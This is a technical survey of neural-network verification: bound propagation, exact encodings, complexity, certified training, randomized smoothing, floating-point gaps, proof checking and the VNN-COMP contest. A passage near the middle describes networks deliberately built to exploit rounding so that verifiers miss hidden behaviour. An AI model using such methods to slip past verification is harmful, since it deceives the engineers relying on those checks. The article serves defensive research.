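In the third row, g equals x, which is harmless because x can only be 0. A verifier that ignored this condition and used the whole box would get [−1, 1]. With no ReLUs left to split, it could never settle a property that is true. Xu and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2020, along with the fact that some earlier work had assumed branch and bound to be complete. They solved the problem by calling a linear programming solver, which enforces the conditions, but only when the quick bounds left no alternative.

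*Beta-CROWN* (2021) avoids most of these calls by writing the conditions into the bound. In the third row, x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx from the formula can only lower it, for any β of at least zero:

g(x) = x ≥ x − βx.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is zero on the whole box, so the verifier gets the correct lower bound without working out which inputs satisfy the condition. The condition −x ≥ 0 gives the upper bound in the same way. In a real network, the verifier adjusts the α and β values together. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this turns thousands of cases into matrix multiplications that a graphics processor can run in parallel. In its 2021 tests, *Beta-CROWN* was 100 to 1,000 times faster than verifiers running on ordinary processors.

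### Exact encodings

Older verifiers instead wrote the network and the opposite of the desired property as a list of constraints, then used a general solver to look for a solution, which would be a counterexample. Urban and Miné trace this approach to Pulina and Tacchella, whose first case study had one hidden layer of three neurons with curved activation functions. Approximating those curves ten times more precisely made the encoding 100 times larger.

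For g, the constraints are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a − b − x and y ≥ 0.1. An output of exactly 0.1 would be allowed, but including it in the search does no harm here. A second search covers y ≤ −0.1. Everything except the two ReLUs is linear. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, could handle the linear part by starting from a trial solution and repairing violated constraints one at a time. A naive extension to ReLUs would try every combination of on and off, which means solving 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs.

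Katz and colleagues' solver, which they introduced in *Reluplex*, postpones those choices by treating a violated ReLU as one more thing to repair. On g, such a search might start with every variable at zero. Then y is too small, so the solver raises a to 0.1, which brings y up to 0.1. The linear constraints now hold, but a is 0.1 while ReLU(x) is 0. The solver raises x to 0.1 to match, which pulls y back to 0, so it raises a to 0.2, and the mismatch returns. When the solver has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits it into two cases:

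- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and y = −b. Since b can't be negative, y can't reach 0.1.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0. Since −x can't be negative, b = −x and y = 0.

Neither case contains a counterexample. One split settled both ReLUs, because the limit on x also fixed the state of the second. Similarly, in the larger ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Checking property 3 took 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, although each network has roughly 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. The solver also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it, so if that was the fifth of eight nested splits, it can undo the last three at once.

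Mixed-integer programming hands the choice to a solver that can restrict some variables to whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding of a = ReLU(z) with an extra quantity s and a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the constraints are:

a − s = z, 0 ≤ a ≤ u(1 − d), 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·d.

When d = 0, s must be zero and a equals z, so the ReLU is on. When d = 1, a must be zero and z equals −s, so the ReLU is off. The solver first allows fractional values of d, which turns the constraints into exactly the triangle from linear relaxation, so its first upper bound for g is again 0.5. It then branches on the switches until the bound reaches zero.

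The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but loose values make it slow to solve. If someone entered −100 and 100 for the two ReLUs in g, the first upper bound would be 50 instead of 0.5. α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues say uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, therefore first computes tight limits for the hidden neurons with its own linear bounds. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple problems to the commercial solver Gurobi without such preparation. It solved three in about a second each but ran out of time after four hours on the other five, which required case-splitting. Their own solver finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

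### Why no method is fast on every network

These methods have become much faster, but they face a limit that better engineering probably can't remove. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given specification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Mathematicians widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems.

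Katz and colleagues gave the first proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange agree with its conclusion, but they found and repaired errors in both halves of the argument. For membership in NP, the original proof used the counterexample itself as the evidence, without showing that it could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list that records whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves only a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly.

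The other half shows how to build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute each piece:

- "not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise.
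- "and" adds up the clauses, so the output here is 3 exactly when all three are true.

Setting X₀ to true and X₁ and X₂ to false gives an output of 3. Changing X₂ to true makes the second clause false and lowers the output to 2. A verifier that proved the output never reaches 3 would also prove that the formula has no solution.

However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every clause evaluates to 1, even in a formula that can't be satisfied. The construction needs a part that detects such values, and the one Katz and colleagues used would not have detected 0.5. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and add to the specification that it must be zero for every input.

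The verification problem remains NP-complete for a network with a single hidden layer and one output, even when every weight and bias is limited to zero, one negative value or one positive value. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a verifier can then try every combination of their states.

The theorem means that any complete verifier will probably be extremely slow on some networks. It doesn't identify which ones, and networks built from logic puzzles, like those in the proof, have little in common with networks trained on photographs. Within a small input region, many ReLUs in a trained network never change state, so the difficulty of verification depends on how many can. The theorem doesn't limit how fast incomplete methods can be.

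König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured how often complete verifiers reach an answer. He checked the local robustness of networks from the verification literature on 100 images each, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, at least one of three verifiers running on graphics processors settled 2,308 of 2,500 problems. For networks that classify small colour photographs, the figure was 2,364 of 2,500. The verifiers settled more than 90% of these problems despite NP-completeness, though networks in the verification literature may be easier to verify than those in commercial use.

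König counted 2,180 proofs of robustness for the digits. The photographs produced only 102 proofs and 2,262 counterexamples. The number of proofs may be too high, because some verifiers don't return counterexamples by default and König counted those cases as proofs. A faster verifier would have made little difference for the photograph networks, since most of the properties were false.

### Training networks that can be verified

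A network that isn't robust can be fixed by training it differently. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to score the correct class above the others on each example, while certified training adjusts them to raise a lower bound on that lead over a whole region around the example. It computes the bound at every step with one of the fast methods above, such as interval bounds. CORA, for instance, can train networks by passing batches of zonotopes through them. Adversarial training, Casadio and colleagues' method of training on the worst points, also improves robustness but doesn't compute a bound.

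Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Part of this loss comes from robustness itself. Suppose 1,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of dogs and 0.01 darker in pictures of cats. A linear classifier that adds up these differences gives a typical dog picture a score of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in favour of dog, which is strong evidence. But if every pixel may change by 0.03, the worst change subtracts 30 and leaves −20. Smaller weights don't help, since they shrink the 10 and the 30 in proportion. Certified training would push these weights towards zero, and the classifier would lose real evidence about which animal is in the picture.

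Loose bounds cause a further loss. The function g always returns zero, as does a network whose weights are all zero. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 0] for the all-zero network and [−2, 2] for g, so training with intervals would penalise g for outputs it never produces. This discourages any design in which large terms cancel, including designs that would have been accurate and robust. Tighter bounds reduce the penalty but make each training step slower.

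A certified accuracy figure should therefore appear with the ordinary accuracy and the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. A network that answers "dog" to everything is robust at any radius, but on ten equally common classes both its ordinary and its certified accuracy are 10%. A larger radius takes in more evidence of the kind in the example above, so certified accuracy at one radius gives little information about certified accuracy at another.

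### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for any of these methods, randomized smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee without analysing the network's interior.

If we test g on 1,000 random values of x and all of them satisfy the specification, we can say with 99.9% confidence that violations make up less than 0.7% of the range, because if they made up more, the chance of all 1,000 tests passing would have been less than one in a thousand. There could still be a violation somewhere in the range, and an attacker would look for it.

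Smoothing closes this gap by changing the classifier. Instead of running the network f once on an image, the system runs it on many copies, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Call this voting classifier F. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap almost completely. The share of votes can therefore change only gradually, however erratic f is. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning class would receive a share p of all possible votes, with p above one half, then F keeps its decision within the radius

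r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a bell curve below it. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody knows p exactly, so the system has to estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 votes are unanimous, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises only to about 0.95. The radius measures straight-line distance over all pixel values together. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a radius of 0.62 covers a change of 0.011 in every value at once, slightly less than three brightness steps.

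Unlike a proof of local robustness, smoothing makes a guarantee only about the smoothed classifier F. The underlying network f may still misclassify a picture right next to the original, so the guarantee is lost if an engineer deploys f alone to save time. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence per image, an evaluation of 10,000 images could be expected to include up to about ten with an overstated radius. When F is in use, its vote is also a sample, so a close vote may come out wrong unless the system declines to answer.

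In return, the method works for any network that is practical to run thousands of times per image. It reduces accuracy in a different way, since f has to recognise pictures through the noise. A larger σ can extend the radius, but it also hides more of the picture.

Other tools also offer probabilistic guarantees as well as proofs. NNV normally uses star sets, but Kaulen and colleagues report that it can also use a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A positive result from NNV is therefore either a proof or a statistical claim, depending on the method used.

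## What can still go wrong in a verified system: arithmetic, code and the verifier

A proof about a neural network covers only the object that the verifier analysed, which is rarely the program that runs in the aircraft or the car. The word "verified" can refer to four different things:

- the ideal function, which computes with real numbers of unlimited precision
- the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation
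- the compiled program, including the code that prepares the inputs
- the training code that produced the weights.

Most verifiers prove properties of the ideal function.

### How rounding can reverse a verdict

Most networks store their numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show the effect on SoftSign, a simple activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, SoftSign always rises with x. Its value at 15 is 15/16, or 0.9375, so this specification is true:

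for every x, if x ≥ 15, then SoftSign(x) ≥ 0.9375.

In 32-bit arithmetic it is false. One counterexample is an input of about 15.0000029:

1. The program adds 1. The exact sum, about 16.0000029, lies halfway between two numbers that the format can store, 16.0000019 and 16.0000038.
2. The standard rounding rule picks 16.0000038.
3. The program now divides by a number that is slightly too large and gets 0.93749994, just below the limit.

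A sound verifier for real numbers would correctly report the property as proved, and the program would still violate it.

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. If the program does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that the order depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs the network processes at once.

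Errors this small seldom change a decision. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested when they do, using a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can change as the input changes. The certifier declares an input robust at radius ε if the lead is greater than L × ε. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified the certifier, which calculates with exact fractions and so introduces no rounding errors of its own.

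Murray still found pairs of inputs that broke its guarantees when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic. For three untampered networks, these pairs appeared at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, whereas the usual radii are 0.141 to 0.3. He then searched around the certified test images at the usual radii and found no violations. The rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the check by a wide margin, but the certifier had checked neither of these facts.

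### Networks built to exploit the gap

An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding. Murray added a large constant to the neurons in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.35 or 0.40 and then subtracting it gives 0.375 in both cases.

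The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust, and Murray found violations for 24 of them. On a similar network for small colour photographs, he disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher because his search could miss violations.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on where they run. One classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All ten verifier configurations they tried, including three of β-CROWN, missed the hidden behaviour in a network that depended on numerical precision and in the hardest of the networks that depended on the order of operations.

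Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier that is sound for the ideal function can still be unsound for the deployed network. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier wouldn't help, because it would still analyze a function that nobody runs. These attacks matter most to a company that verifies a network it got from someone else. They are weaker evidence about networks a company trains itself, for which Murray's first experiment is the better guide.

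### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray keeps the Lipschitz check but requires a larger lead, to allow for the most that rounding could shift the scores at any input within the radius. A larger Lipschitz constant couldn't account for rounding, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had disproved. Little accuracy was lost except on the photograph network, where measuring the network at higher precision recovered most of the loss. Under the same conditions, the 32-bit version of GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, could certify almost nothing on four of five networks, because it allowed for much more rounding error in its own arithmetic.

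Murray proved his theory in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). But the certifier he tested is a separate Python program without such a proof. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory assumes the standard rounding rule.

Engineers can also make the deployed arithmetic predictable. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if its precision, rounding and order of operations never vary and the verifier follows them exactly. These conditions rule out some of the optimisations that make graphics processors fast.

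### From the network to the compiled program

A verifier usually works on an exported copy of the network. George, Cruden and colleagues explain in *TorchLean* (2026) that some export tools record the operations from a single run, so they can leave out steps that the model performs only on other inputs. The copy can also differ from the deployed program because of ordinary programming mistakes, such as padding the edges of an image differently or putting its data in a different order.

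Mismatched units can also cause errors. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. If the surrounding program supplied distances in metres, the network would receive 488 for an intruder at 1,600 feet, and a proof of the property would not cover that input.

In principle, engineers could avoid these problems by verifying the program's source code, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs for which they knew the right answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect verdicts on 3%, so about a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. Most programs got no verdict. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

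Mathematical functions such as tanh also caused difficulty, because the C standard library leaves their exact behaviour to each implementation. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the results.

A proof about source code may not cover the machine code compiled from it. According to Urban and Miné, aviation rules accept source-level verification for the final program only if the compilation process is certified too. Aircraft software developers can use CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. The proof assumes that the source contains no operations that the C standard leaves undefined, so developers first check for these with the analyser Astrée. This combination works for conventional flight software, but Manino and colleagues' results suggest that the source-level proof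 is still missing for neural networks.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. The annual verification competition gives some indication of how often they return wrong results. In 2025, the organisers found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows how many results in the main track were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

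| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors, but it doesn't attempt proofs. It samples inputs, adjusts the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The other tools together had seven faulty results under the exact rule, while NeuralSAT and CORA alone settled more than 4,300 problems correctly. Some of the seven may be missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

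The more lenient rule produced more errors. Its leniency applies to counterexamples, and accepting one means marking every contrary proof as wrong. Suppose a specification forbids outputs of 1 or more, and the network's largest output is 0.9999995. The property holds, but with the tolerance, the input that produces this output counts as a counterexample, and a tool that proved the property loses points. The published figures fit this explanation. SobolBox's accepted "holds" answers fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, and its errors rose by the same number. The fall and rise are also equal for each of the other four tools. The right-hand column is therefore a poor measure of how often verifiers are wrong.

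The organisers changed the rule in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample must now satisfy the input conditions exactly, and that its output, recomputed with fixed versions of the software, must violate the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the recomputation also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the software.

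### Benchmarks with known answers

In most of the competition, a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample; otherwise it earns full points. To keep the problems difficult, benchmark designers often remove cases where a quick attack finds a counterexample, but those cases could have exposed a false proof. The designers of a benchmark for image transformers warn that theirs may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason.

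Two of the 2025 benchmarks address the problem by using test cases whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles translated into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half the puzzles have a solution and half don't, so the organisers can detect when a verifier misses a solution or reports one that doesn't exist. However, the networks are artificial, and a verifier that handles them correctly may still have bugs in code that runs only on other kinds of network.

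*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to misclassify preselected inputs while remaining correct and robust almost everywhere else. Quick attacks tend to miss these planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, which can't be valid. *SoundnessBench* found bugs in three leading verifiers using 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The competition's version contains only false properties, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug.

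Like any tests, these benchmarks can't rule out a wrong answer about the next network.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Another remedy is to require evidence for each answer. A counterexample is already evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. If the property holds, the verifier needs to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are usually too complex to verify directly, so it makes more sense to verify only the checker.

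For example, when the solver in the previous section searched the small network g for an output y of at least 0.1, the case x ≥ 0 left it with three constraints, where b is the output of the second ReLU:

y = −b, b ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.1.

Adding the two inequalities gives y + b ≥ 0.1. But the equation requires y + b to be 0, so this gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible. The proof lists which constraints to add and in what proportions. The checker does the addition, repeats this for the case x ≤ 0, and confirms that the two cases cover every input. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the split. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every contradictory set of linear constraints has a short refutation of this kind.

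*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The checker goes through the tree of cases and adds up constraints, without needing division. If rounding has led Marabou to a false result, the check fails at one of the cases and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Marabou also has to switch off some of its optimisations while it records a proof. Short proofs may not always be possible, because a method that always produced them would show that NP equals coNP, which is a major open question in computer science.

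Proofs can be made much shorter. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps, and its best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Elboher and colleagues propose merging similar neurons first, then proving both that the smaller network has the property and that its possible outputs include all of the original's. They had not evaluated this idea when they published it.

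The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program, and its floating-point calculations raised the same doubts as the verifier's. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. It includes formal proofs of the new checker's correctness and of the mathematics the checker relies on, including Farkas' lemma.

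Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would largely remove the need to trust the verifier. But a checked proof about the ideal function doesn't cover the network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs a separate argument.

### Proofs about training code and data

A mistake in the training code can produce a worse network, but it doesn't invalidate a proof about the finished network, because the verifier checks the final weights regardless of how training produced them. Such a mistake may be hard to notice. Training relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error. If the code calculates them slightly wrongly, the network may still learn, but less well, and the developers may blame the data.

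In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill built Certigrad, a training system written in the proof assistant Lean, and proved that the gradients it estimates from random samples are correct on average. The proof assumed real-number arithmetic, but the system ran in floating point.

TorchLean, which uses the current version of Lean, covers much more of the process. Developers can define, train and run a network in a style similar to PyTorch's, and TorchLean checks bounds from outside verifiers against the same definition of the network. This addresses the export problem because there is no separate copy that could differ from the original. George and colleagues also make each layer's dimensions part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together before the network runs.

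TorchLean's main theorem about training states that the gradient calculation is correct for any supported network whose individual operations meet certain conditions. The conditions matter because ReLU, for example, has no derivative at zero. The theorem doesn't cover the fast routines that run on graphics processors, which TorchLean treats as external components, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will perform well.

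*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) cites work by other researchers in different proof assistants, including a verification of simple classifiers in Isabelle/HOL and proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) about how well a trained model will perform on new data.

Writing such proofs has traditionally taken experts a great deal of time, but that may be changing. Murray developed his Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself. This division of labour is reasonable because Rocq rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, but can't check whether a theorem's statement matches what its author intended.

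In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe that few verification methods cover the whole process of building a model, and that data processing is a particular gap. They attribute part of the difficulty to specifications, since it is hard to define an unbiased dataset formally. Some requirements are easier to state, for instance that no patient's record should appear in both the training and test data, because the overlap would make the model look more accurate than it is.

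## How far verification of machine learning has grown as a research field

Neural-network verifiers can solve far more problems, and far larger ones, than they could in 2010. The evidence that more people now work on verification is weaker.

### From three hidden neurons to a yearly contest

Pulina and Tacchella published their case study on a network with three hidden neurons in 2010. Interest in verifying neural networks grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make accurate classifiers give wrong answers. Ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed this weakness, so a guarantee about all nearby inputs became more attractive. Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017. In 2018, researchers at ETH Zurich applied abstract interpretation to image classifiers, and CROWN and a survey by Huang and colleagues appeared.

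VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, grew out of a 2019 workshop, according to its website. In February 2020 the organisers invited entries for the first contest, according to *vnn list*, the archive of the community's mailing list. A call for the third workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning went out on the same day.

The contest now takes place at the International Symposium on AI Verification. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, calls the 2026 symposium the ninth, while Ladner and colleagues call it the third. The higher number fits a count that includes the earlier workshops, since a yearly series that held its third meeting in 2020 would hold its ninth in 2026. Both counts are defensible, but the higher one makes the field look more established.

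### What the contest measures

Each problem in the contest consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a set of related problems forms a benchmark. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, while a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportionate scores. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

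The organisers didn't rank the entrants in 2020. In 2021 they standardised the file formats and the hardware, and in 2022 they automated the evaluation. They later increased the penalty for wrong answers, and in 2024 they split the benchmarks into a regular and an extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2025 the organisers stopped awarding extra points for speed.

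Twelve teams entered the competition in 2021, eleven in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight entered in 2025, but one withdrew during the evaluation, leaving seven in the ranking. Eleven teams submitted thirteen tools in July 2026. The number of teams has recovered from its 2023 low but remains below its 2021 level.

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The table gives the regular-track scores for its last two wins, using the 2025 ranking that required counterexamples to violate the property exactly. Percentages show each tool's share of the maximum score.

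| Tool | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 (98%) | 2344.0 (98%) |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2278.6 (95%) |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (77%) | 1813.6 (76%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (89%) | 1725.5 (72%) |
| NNV | 796.4 (50%) | 1149.5 (48%) |
| CORA | 987.2 (62%) | 1055.5 (44%) |

The maximum rose because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, but seven of the eight additions had been in the extended track the year before, and participants voted to move them to the regular track. The extended track shrank from nine benchmarks to six. Across both tracks, five new benchmarks raised the total from 25 to 30.

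Scores measure how well a tool did compared with its competitors, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that it solved most of the problems. α,β-CROWN received the full 100 on a new benchmark of hard image-classification problems for solving 38 out of 60. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the whole regular track, but just over a third of the solved problems came from a single benchmark, the sentence classifiers of safeNLP.

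Another entrant's unconfirmed proofs can also lower a tool's score. α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points on a benchmark of image transformers because it proved only 123 of the 200 problems, while ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all of them. No tool found a counterexample, but this benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs, as noted earlier, so nobody knows whether all of ACT's proofs are valid. There is some reason to doubt them, since ACT gave faulty answers for seven of the eight false properties on a benchmark of slanted handwritten digits.

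Penalties decided third place. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems but received no score for the benchmark because of 86 faulty results. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

### A runner-up that took two months to write

The verifier Vibecheck came second in its first year. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Both are on the team behind nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh.

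Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers and was the only tool to receive full marks on the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which tests for false proofs. These results are encouraging but don't prove that Vibecheck is sound.

The verifier combines known techniques such as zonotopes, star sets and adjustable slopes for ReLU bounds, so its success reflects years of published research. But if a small team with an AI assistant can now build a leading verifier this quickly, the number of tools may grow faster than the number of researchers. The number of teams would then be a better guide to the size of the community than the number of tools.

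### Faster answers and richer specifications

Because scores are relative, progress is easier to see on a benchmark that stays the same. One such benchmark covers ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The contest checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

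Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors, but better methods also matter. Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN's bounds with adjustable slopes but no branch and bound. It solved only 92 of the 186 problems.

SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 problems in a benchmark of malware classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all 150, so the benchmark has become too easy to distinguish simple tools from advanced ones.

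Verifiers can also handle a wider range of properties. In 2026 the contest adopted version 2.0 of its specification format, which allows nonlinear formulas, several networks, and several runs of the same network. Previously, researchers had to build such features into the network itself. Every benchmark in the regular track was available in the new format.

Four new extended benchmarks require it. One contains 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, all of them false, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. On another, which involves several kinds of input, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved any problems.

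### Why parameter counts mislead

Claims about progress often cite the number of parameters (weights and biases) in the largest network verified. For each benchmark, the table lists the number of parameters, the property to be verified, and the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can change | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
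| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem and only 62% of the transformer problems. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow just one pixel to change. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a small patch of the image, so most of these neurons keep the same value when one pixel changes. The change spreads in later layers, but many ReLUs may still be unable to switch on or off, which would make the problem easier because the difficulty comes from the ReLUs that can switch.

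Parameters are also distributed unevenly. About nine-tenths of VGG-16's weights are in its last three layers, which contain fewer than 10,000 of its millions of ReLUs. A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters could therefore refer to a fairly small question about one pixel.

The lattice networks are large because their designers stacked separate calculations into one network, which left many weights equal to zero. The networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can also divide the input square into small pieces. Five tools solved all 32 problems.

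The drone benchmark has only 275 parameters, but the property being verified must hold throughout a ring of states around the target. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than nine of its 80 problems.

The Relusplitter benchmark tests how a network's internal structure affects verification. Its program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. This makes a property of the network harder to prove without changing whether it is true. NeuralSAT solved 108 of the benchmark's 120 problems, which include both original and rewritten networks, and PyRAT solved 94.

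Counting solved problems can also mislead. All 36 solutions for the traffic-sign classifiers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of these networks robust on any test image. Learning that a classifier isn't robust is useful to an engineer who needs a robust one, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

The networks in the contest can also differ from those in ordinary use. For the transformer benchmark, the designers reduced the number of layers and replaced a standard operation with one that is easier to verify. The resulting networks correctly sort only about 60% of small photographs into ten classes. Another benchmark covers neural networks that help databases locate records. The original system chooses between several networks, but the designers replaced it with one larger network because verifiers couldn't easily handle the choice.

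Current tools sometimes fail even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier failed to finish on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%.

For one pair of classifiers, those failures make it impossible to say which is more robust. The table gives the results for small photographs at a radius of 2/255.

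| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

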